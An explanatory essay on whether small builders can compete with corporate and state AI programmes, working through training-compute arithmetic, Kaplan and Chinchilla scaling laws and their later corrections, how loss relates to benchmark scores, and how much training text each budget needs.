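# Individually Trained AI versus State and Corporate Training Programmes: The Role of Compute and Data

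## Who trains AI systems, and what competing means

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more developing their most capable models, and some governments fund national efforts. Individuals and small groups also train models, sometimes on one rented chip. Whether they can match a company or a state depends on what "match" means and on what a capable model requires, chiefly computing power ("compute") and data.

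### What training is, and how to count it

A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A small language model has about a billion parameters, and the largest have a trillion or more. Training starts with random parameters. The developer feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable.

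Researchers call the measure of error the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*: about 0.7 when *p* is one half, about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, and zero only when the model is certain and right. Training lowers the average loss. Text suits this procedure well because, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out, one passage yields many examples, because the trainer can cut it off at any point and have the model predict what follows. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, and the biggest models now learn from tens of trillions.

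Training a model to predict text at this scale is called pre-training. It produces a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour by training it further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program or a person can score. Running the finished model is called inference, which uses compute each time but does not change the parameters.

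The unit of account for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model. The usual estimate, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. Processing a token takes 2, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about 4 more. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case only the active ones count. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a public database of training runs, also has a second method for developers who publish nothing about their model's size. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their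 top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of top speed they reach in practice. That share is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, because chips spend much of their time idle, waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

### Ways to train one's own

People who say they trained their own model may have done quite different things. The most demanding approach is to train from scratch, which means starting from random parameters and paying for all the computation. People with little money far more often take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it a little further. A group can also pool machines its members already own and train one model across them over the internet.

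The draft report *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* estimates that the compute for a commercially useful model costs around 10 million dollars when training from scratch and around 10,000 dollars when further training an existing model. One of its examples is VibeThinker, which the Chinese social media company Weibo built on a small open-weight mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. VibeThinker beat Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2025, on selected mathematics and coding tests, but this does not show that it is the better model overall.

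Further training also complicates how compute is counted. Epoch AI includes the compute of the original model in the total for any model built on it, and records the further training in a separate column. Suppose a hobbyist spends 1,000 dollars on further training a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. Epoch AI would count the result as a 10²⁴-FLOP model, although the hobbyist paid for roughly 1/2,000 of that compute. This method is right for assessing what capability the hobbyist now has, but misleading for assessing whether the hobbyist could have managed without the organisation that did the pre-training.

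### Three tiers of builder

Builders fall into three rough tiers by budget. A small builder is an individual or small group with about $100 to $100,000 to spend on training. The low end can come from personal spending money, and the high end from a grant or savings.

University laboratories, non-profit institutes and start-ups mostly have larger budgets, up to some tens of millions of dollars. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) looked at models that stand out for efficiency, openness or scientific use, and found that training one cost between a few thousand dollars and a few tens of millions. Several organisations sometimes share that cost. Hugging Face runs a large website for sharing open models, so it has an interest in showing that modest budgets suffice. The range also covers only models that worked and whose costs could be traced, which probably makes low-budget training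 look more successful than it is. Still, the paper shows that organisations do train notable models for less than a hundred million dollars.

A large programme is a company's or state's effort to develop models with a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Using the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that MiniMax spent 141 million dollars on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent 216 million, which places both near the bottom of this range. OpenAI spent about 5 billion in 2024. All three companies spent most of the money on work other than the final training runs.

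OpenAI has since grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the industry's standard unit for comparing computing power. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly 50 billion dollars, which also covers running its products. States can join this tier by building their own systems or by funding companies. South Korea put public money into K-EXAONE, a model with 236 billion parameters, as part of a national technology strategy.

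### What the money buys

Turning dollars into FLOP takes three numbers. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assume that a training run gets 40 per cent of that, and that an hour on the chip rents for 3 dollars. Then

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 3 dollars ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

A small builder with 1,000 dollars can therefore buy about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while a large programme with a billion dollars can buy about 5 × 10²⁶, a million times as much.

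The formula for training compute illustrates that factor. With 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one could train a model of a billion parameters on 80 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of the text GPT-3 was trained on. With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one could train a model with a trillion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many of each. Renting a single H100 for two weeks costs 1,000 dollars, and the same chip would need about 38,000 years to do the billion-dollar run.

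Published compute estimates for OpenAI's older models help place the budgets in between. The figures for GPT-1 and GPT-4 below come from a New York Times article published in Italian by Internazionale as *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). For GPT-2, that article gives 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10²¹, a typical gap between such estimates.

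| Budget | Training compute | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about three times GPT-1 (2018) |
| 1,000 dollars | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | a tenth to a fifth of GPT-2 (2019) |
| 100,000 dollars | 5 × 10²² FLOP | ten to twenty times GPT-2 |
| 10 million dollars | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about a quarter of GPT-4 (2023) |
| 1 billion dollars | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 (2025) |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the best-documented training run at the top of the table. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, in a summary from September 2026, still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost 490 million dollars. This cost is lower than the table suggests because Epoch AI prices the chip at about 2 dollars an hour and its figures imply a utilisation of more than 50 per cent. It warns that the inputs rest largely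 on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Internazionale puts its training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice that of Grok 4, but cautions that the large companies do not publish details and that all such numbers are estimates. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) describes the same run as 100,000 chips working for 90 to 120 days at 2.50 to 3.50 dollars per chip-hour, which comes to between 500 million and a billion dollars. That many H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would have delivered only 3 or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the two accounts agree only if the chips ran two to three times as fast, which is plausible for newer ones.

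These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. Those in Epoch AI's least certain category could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. The price of compute also changes, and sometimes rises. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found H100s at 3.99 dollars an hour from the rental firms Lambda and Runpod, and at 5.97 on one of Amazon's prepaid plans. Denain and Wu assume 1.50 to 3 dollars an hour, but only 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training. Such differences shift the exchange rate between dollars and compute by a factor of two or three, probably to the small builder's disadvantage, since someone who rents eight chips for a weekend pays the list price. But even if the estimate for the largest run were 31 times too high, the gap would still be more than thirty-thousandfold.

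The million-fold gap also changes over time. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A builder who spends 1,000 dollars every year falls further behind in compute unless chips get cheaper at the same pace.

### Four meanings of "outcompete"

A small builder might hope to beat a large programme on highest capability, capability per dollar, or one chosen task, or in a contest where only rank counts. Evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

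Most people take competing to mean building the most capable model, the one that can do the most across the widest range of work, at any price. The million-fold gap in compute directly affects who can do this, although compute alone does not decide the outcome, even among the largest developers. Infobae reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on several standard tests, including one of coding and one of formal mathematics. When two models are this close, which one counts as most capable depends partly on who picks the tests.

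A model can lead on capability per dollar while lagging well behind in absolute capability. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* compares the price of a million tokens of output from two models of late 2025: 14 dollars for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 41 cents for a version of DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from China. The draft attaches "significant caveats" to the comparison. Customer prices are also not training costs, and DeepSeek is not a small builder. Still, the example shows why a buyer with a large volume of routine work might prefer the weaker model.

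Success on one chosen task is a much better goal for the small builder, because a model that only has to translate, for example, can leave out nearly everything else. The same draft describes a translation model from Tencent with 7 billion parameters that matches or outperforms Google's far larger Gemini 3 Pro. By the formula above, training it on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 100,000 dollars, the very top of a small builder's range. Compute for the final run was therefore not the obstacle. But the example is limited evidence of what a small builder can do, since Tencent is among China's largest technology companies and the sum leaves out its engineers, its data and the earlier version of the model on which it built.

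In other contests, only rank counts. Two trading programs that spot the same mispriced share cannot both buy it, and an attacker's software either gets past the defender's or fails. Suppose a small builder's system cuts its error rate from 20 per cent to 2, while a rival's goes from 10 per cent to 1. If the job requires an error rate below 5 per cent, the small builder's system has become useful, but in a head-to-head contest it is still the weaker side. Technology executives tend to describe their own industry this way. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report the executives' argument that those with the most computing power will build the most advanced systems and take the biggest share of the profit.

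### Why people care

If the executives are right, a handful of organisations will have the most advanced AI capability, and everyone else will use it on those organisations' terms. Hugging Face objects to the race for scale partly for this reason. It sees academic researchers, non-profits and even governments losing influence because they cannot afford to take part.

Concentration does make regulation easier, however, because very large training runs are few, expensive and hard to hide, so a law can target them with a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of that size costs 20 million dollars, which no small builder can afford. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found only 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold.

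Such a threshold works as long as dangerous capability takes a lot of compute to develop. It would miss a small builder who trained a dangerous model from scratch with little compute, and it may also miss one who started from somebody else's large model. According to Epoch AI, discussions about how to apply the Act suggested that further-trained versions of a model would not be regulated separately unless they significantly changed the risk of the original.

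## How performance depends on compute: scaling laws

How much better a model the million-fold gap in compute buys depends on how quickly performance improves as compute grows. Researchers measure this on small models, using the loss, and call the formula they arrive at a scaling law. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest form, for the loss L at compute C:

L = L∞ + A × C^−α

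L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used. It is above zero for language because most sentences can continue in several sensible ways, so even a perfect predictor could not be certain of the next token. The rest is the reducible loss, which more compute or data can remove. It follows a power law, so multiplying compute by ten always divides the reducible loss by the same number, 10^α. For language models α is small, so a modest reduction in loss requires a very large multiple of compute.

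### How to measure a scaling law

The researcher first trains small models of perhaps ten sizes, each on several different amounts of text, and tunes the settings of every run so that none does badly for unrelated reasons. She records the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the final loss for each run. She then chooses a formula with a few unknown constants and uses a program to find the values that best fit the data. If she plots the logarithm of the reducible loss against the logarithm of compute, she gets a nearly straight line with slope −α. She can extend this line to forecast the loss at compute budgets that nobody has used yet.

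A formula with enough constants will fit almost any set of points, so careful researchers leave their largest runs out of the fit and check the forecast against them. *Skaling* (2026), for instance, fits its formulas to 302 runs and tests them on other runs, including those of seven models with 2.3 to 25 billion parameters, trained on 126 to 453 billion tokens. The 302 runs took about 5 × 10²² FLOP in total, or 100,000 dollars' worth of compute, which is the entire budget of the best-funded small builder. A company about to spend a billion dollars on one run can easily justify that expense. The small builder has to rely on published laws, which are free but may not suit her data or her type of model.

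### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the best use of a budget

Others had already found power laws in machine learning, but *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) turned them into a planning tool and, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), gave them their name. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a similar-sized one with 48 narrower layers.

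A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. For the next two years, developers roughly followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

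Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated instead that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate as each other, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For a given budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models could not make good use of the text and the largest were trained on too little of it. Third, they fitted one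 formula to all the runs. The three estimates of the exponent relating the best model size to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against Kaplan's 0.73.

The team calculated that Gopher's compute would have produced a better model if used to train one about a quarter of the size on over four times as much text. To test this prediction, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent, and did better on nearly every other test. The comparison is strong because both models used the same amount of compute, but it involves only two runs at that scale, and Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test material.

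The small builder can copy this improvement for free. For 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1,000 dollars, the 20-to-1 rule gives about 2 billion parameters and 41 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

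### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which understates how well short runs can perform.

Later work mostly points to other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, noticed that Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into a list of numbers and encode its position in the text. These make up a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be half the total in a very small one. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters Kaplan's way, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's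 0.73. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them. Training those five models once takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a dollar's worth of compute, so a small builder could have run this experiment. It helped explain an error that had affected some of the most expensive models of its day.

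Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated Kaplan's experiment on two datasets. They traced the gap between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's results to three causes: compute in the network's last layer that had not been counted, a warm-up period at the start of training that was too long for small models, and settings that had not been retuned for each model size. Correcting all three reproduced Chinchilla's result. The gradual lowering of the learning rate, which Hoffmann's team had blamed for the gap, was not essential to this result.

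Chinchilla also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to check the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted to all their runs. Without the original data, they recovered 240 points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. The formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, and the formula's reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding in the published constants added to the inaccuracy. Besiroglu and colleagues' new fit gives a ratio of about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods.

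Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts of Chinchilla's models differed by up to 15.2 per cent from what a standard formula gives, but that using either set of counts made no meaningful difference to the 20-to-1 rule. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that the method of fixed budgets and valleys produces systematic errors when researchers treat each valley as a simple parabola and extrapolate, and finds signs of the problem in well-known studies. These errors change the estimated best size of a model at a given budget, but not the finding that the loss falls slowly as compute grows.

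### From parameters and tokens to compute

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted has two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss the formula allows, however large the model and its training text. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, developers still base their use of scaling laws in pre-training on this form. The table gives the original and corrected constants.

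| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

To find the best split of a budget, one uses the estimate C = 6ND from the previous section. It fixes the number of tokens once the size is chosen, D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

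At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In words, at the best split a one per cent increase in parameters reduces the loss by as much as a one per cent increase in tokens. If one of the two helped more, the developer could do better by shifting compute towards it. Solving for N and D gives

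N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

With the original constants the exponents are 0.46 and 0.54, and with the corrected ones 0.51 and 0.49. Putting these back into the formula shows that both penalties shrink at the same rate, so that

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

This exponent is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. Kaplan and colleagues had reported about 0.05, but their formula had no floor, so they measured the decline of the whole loss, most of which no amount of compute can remove.

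### A thousand dollars against a billion

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the original constants in a convenient rounded form:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

A small builder with 1,000 dollars can buy 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for which the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.66. For a large programme with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives 0.08. A million times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss about 8.5-fold, and the total loss falls from 2.36 to 1.78. This raises the probability the model gives the correct token from 9 to 17 per cent in a typical case.

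| Budget | Training compute | Reducible loss, original constants | Reducible loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 dollars | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 dollars | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 10 million dollars | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1 billion dollars | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.08 | 0.05 |

If "outcompete" means having the lowest loss, the small builder is behind at every step of this table, because loss keeps falling as compute increases. But she gets a far larger reduction in loss per dollar. By the original constants, going from 100 dollars to 1,000 removes 0.28 of loss, while going from 10 million dollars to a billion removes 0.08. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.155)). With the corrected exponent it takes about 49 times as much, and the million-fold advantage then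 cuts reducible loss 12-fold. The correction therefore makes large budgets somewhat more effective than the commonly cited figure of 90 implies.

These calculations go well beyond the data. The small builder's 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP lies inside the range that Hoffmann's team measured, but 5 × 10²⁶ is more than 100,000 times the largest of their nine budgets and nearly 900 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The original and corrected constants give nearly the same total loss at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.36 and 2.37, but at 5 × 10²⁶ they give 1.78 and 1.86. The original prediction is then below 1.82, the floor under the corrected constants. That floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is more than half of the estimated 0.05 of loss remaining above it. The bottom row of the table therefore shows little more than that the reducible loss is small.

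The reliability of an extrapolation depends on its distance and on the formula used. In a favourable case from physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that a law fitted to small models of particle collisions predicted the loss of five larger ones to within 1 per cent, at up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. That is still far short of a factor of 100,000. With an unsuitable formula, the forecast can fail much sooner. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits a power law without a floor to five public language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. For a model with 12 billion, the predicted loss was 0.50 too low, an error almost as large as the difference between the thousand-dollar and billion-dollar models above. Kaplan and colleagues had foreseen this kind of problem, calculating that their own laws would contradict each other somewhere near a trillion parameters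 and that the trend had to break down by then.

A survey cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that many published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those built on small models are unreliable. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the constants in the Chinchilla formula hold when text is plentiful and the model sees it only once, and such text may run short at the largest compute budgets.

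### Why a small difference in loss can matter a great deal

Small differences in loss per token accumulate over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a model with a total loss of 1.78 assigns the actual text a probability about 10²⁵ times as high as a model with a total loss of 2.36 does. Gundlach and colleagues have a formula for how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. For these two models, the formula gives an average of fewer than five tokens.

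The loss is also an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy. Nearly any model can complete "on the other" with "hand". Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent while nothing else changes. The model now gets most sums right instead of few, but its average loss has fallen by only ln 9 ÷ 100, or 0.022. The gap of 0.08 between the 10-million-dollar and the billion-dollar model could consist of three or four improvements of that size, or a large number of improvements on rarer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress similarly, with larger models mastering ever narrower and less common abilities.

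The reducible loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the floor, is therefore more informative than the total loss. In a thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, adding a string of random tokens to every text raises the loss of every model, although none of them has become worse at language. Only the reducible loss can still be compared with its earlier value.

### From loss to benchmark scores

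Users care about whether a model can do a task, which developers usually test with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions. Scores do not change in proportion to the loss. They tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They stay flat near zero or the level of guessing, climb steeply, then flatten again near the top.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a simple derivation of this shape. Assume that a correct answer consists of T tokens and that the model must get every one of them right. If L now stands for the reducible loss alone, the chance of getting one token right is about e^−L. Treating the tokens as independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

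accuracy = (e^−L)^T = e^(−L × T)

The answer's length therefore multiplies the effect of the loss. The next table applies this to the reducible losses from the original constants.

| Budget | Answer of 1 token | Answer of 10 tokens | Answer of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 39% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1,000 dollars | 52% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 100,000 dollars | 72% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 million dollars | 85% | 20% | 0.04% |
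| 1 billion dollars | 93% | 46% | 2% |

Only the pattern in this table is informative. Real tokens are not independent, the tokens of a hard answer are not like the average token of web text, and post-training can raise a model's score without more pre-training. A real billion-dollar model gets far more than 2 per cent of its 50-token answers right. But the pattern explains how the same million-fold gap in spending can look minor on one task and decisive on another. On one-token answers, the thousand-dollar model gets more than half the billion-dollar model's score. On ten-token answers, it fails almost every time, while the billion-dollar model succeeds nearly half the time.

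For a small builder who wants to succeed at one chosen task, where that task sits on its S-curve matters more than the size of a rival's budget. On the flat lower part, she could use ten times as much compute and see no improvement. On the steep part, ten times as much compute can turn a useless system into a usable one. Near the top, the large programme's extra compute adds only a few points, so she may be able to ignore that advantage.

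Even there, the large programme keeps an advantage in reliability. When errors are rare, the error rate is approximately L × T, so it shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss, and each halving takes roughly 90 times the compute. If a small builder's system made errors on 8.5 per cent of questions, then by this formula a rival with a million times the compute would make errors on about 1 per cent. This can be described as a gap of a few points that is closing or as a lasting 8.5-fold difference in reliability, and the argument over whether small builders will catch up depends largely on which description fits the use.

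Data from real models support the S-curve, with some reservations. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one to MMLU scores, but they lacked measured losses for the models, so they inferred them from parameter and token counts using Chinchilla's formula. Their curve also levels off at 80 per cent only because no model in their data had scored higher. The fit is good evidence that scores flatten out at both ends, but not of the level at which they flatten at the top.

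### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. In three-digit addition, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If such jumps are real, a builder with little compute might learn nothing from her experiments about what a model with ten times the compute could do.

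Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring creates the jump. Fogelson and colleagues' derivation extends this argument, and the table above illustrates it. Scores on ten-token answers barely change up to 1,000 dollars and then climb rapidly, while the same models' scores on single tokens improve steadily throughout. A scorer who gave partial credit for each correct token would see no jump, and could have forecast the climb from the small models.

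One reply is that the strict score is often the right one. A telephone number with one wrong digit does not reach the right person, and a program that crashes on its last line may be worth nothing. For the user, the ability does arrive late and fast, however the underlying probabilities changed. Another reply is that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in its parts. Kaplan and colleagues made this point in 2020 with the phrase "more is different", comparing the loss to economic growth, which can be steady for decades without indicating which technologies will come next. Gundlach and colleagues likewise accept that some abilities follow smooth laws while others look more like discontinuities.

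Fogelson and colleagues respond that even sharp transitions are smooth when examined closely enough. This is probably true, but it does not help a forecaster much, since a smooth curve can still rise too steeply to predict from five small models. The scoring argument seems to me too simple only where a task depends on one skill that the small models lack altogether, because then their partial scores show no trend to extend.

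Researchers could settle the matter by testing whether they can predict a large model's scores before anyone trains it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* notes that predicting performance on tasks from pre-training loss has proved harder than predicting the loss itself. Researchers have had some success with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. When *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* added a floor to its formula, the average error of its LAMBADA forecasts for larger models fell from 22 per cent to 6 on one version of the training text, and from 22 to 10 on another. But each LAMBADA answer is a single word, and on Schaeffer's account scores on a test with such short answers should not jump anyway. Forecasts for long tasks, where one mistake spoils the result, would test his argument much better.

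## Data: how much is needed and who can get it

More compute lowers the loss only if the developer has enough text to spend it on. The 20-to-1 rule gives a first estimate of how much. Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND and solving for D, the number of tokens, gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

The thousand-dollar builder, with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, needs 41 billion tokens, and the billion-dollar programme, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, needs 41 trillion. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a million times the compute requires only a thousand times the text. The last column of the table assumes 100,000 words per book and 0.8 words per token, the ratio that *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives for English.

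| Budget | Parameters | Tokens | Equivalent in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 650 million | 13 billion | 100,000 |
| 1,000 dollars | 2 billion | 41 billion | 330,000 |
| 100,000 dollars | 20 billion | 410 billion | 3.3 million |
| 10 million dollars | 200 billion | 4.1 trillion | 33 million |
| 1 billion dollars | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 330 million |

The bottom row depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters staying at 20 far beyond the range anyone has tested carefully. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the best ratio is the same at every budget if the exponents α and β in the Chinchilla formula are equal. It is then (B/A)^(1/α), which comes to 20 when both exponents are 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A. If the exponents differ, the best ratio changes with the budget. Hoffmann's original constants would put the requirement for a billion-dollar budget at about 93 trillion tokens,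 and the corrected ones at 36 trillion.

### Why developers use more text than the rule recommends

Meta trained the smallest model in its Llama 3 family, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. That comes to about 15 trillion tokens, and the training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The larger model would have had a lower loss but cost nearly ten times as much to run.

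Moderate departures from the rule cost little. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), from the chip maker Cerebras, has a formula for the penalty, fitted to points from Chinchilla's published curves. At τ tokens per parameter and unchanged compute, the loss rises by a fraction of about

0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))²

At 100 tokens per parameter, five times the recommended ratio, this is 1.5 per cent, and the model is less than half the size. A small builder with 1,000 dollars could therefore train a model with 0.9 billion parameters on 91 billion tokens, and it would run comfortably on a laptop.

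The case for small models is stronger if users let the model try a problem several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fix the compute available for answering as well as for training. A model with 1 billion parameters can make 70 attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or 97 per cent. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the rule recommends. However, the models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a user only if she can tell which attempt is right.

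### What anyone can download

Most open collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it holds 130 trillion tokens. Much of this text is repetitive or worthless, so the main work is cleaning it.

FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is one of the largest cleaned versions. Hugging Face extracted the readable text from each page's code, kept the pages in English, used rules to discard spam and fragments, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 15 trillion tokens. To make a stricter selection called FineWeb-Edu, it had a large open-weight model rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and ran the classifier over the whole collection. This left 1.3 trillion tokens. The thousand-dollar run needs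 3 per cent of FineWeb-Edu, so the quantity of text does not limit a small builder working in English. The billion-dollar run would need nearly three times as much text as all of FineWeb.

### What money adds

Large programmes get more text by collecting more widely and by reaching documents that web archives miss. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, twice the previous version's total. Alibaba got some of this text by having another of its models read PDF files page by page, and some by having models write new text. The company also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety so that it could choose among them.

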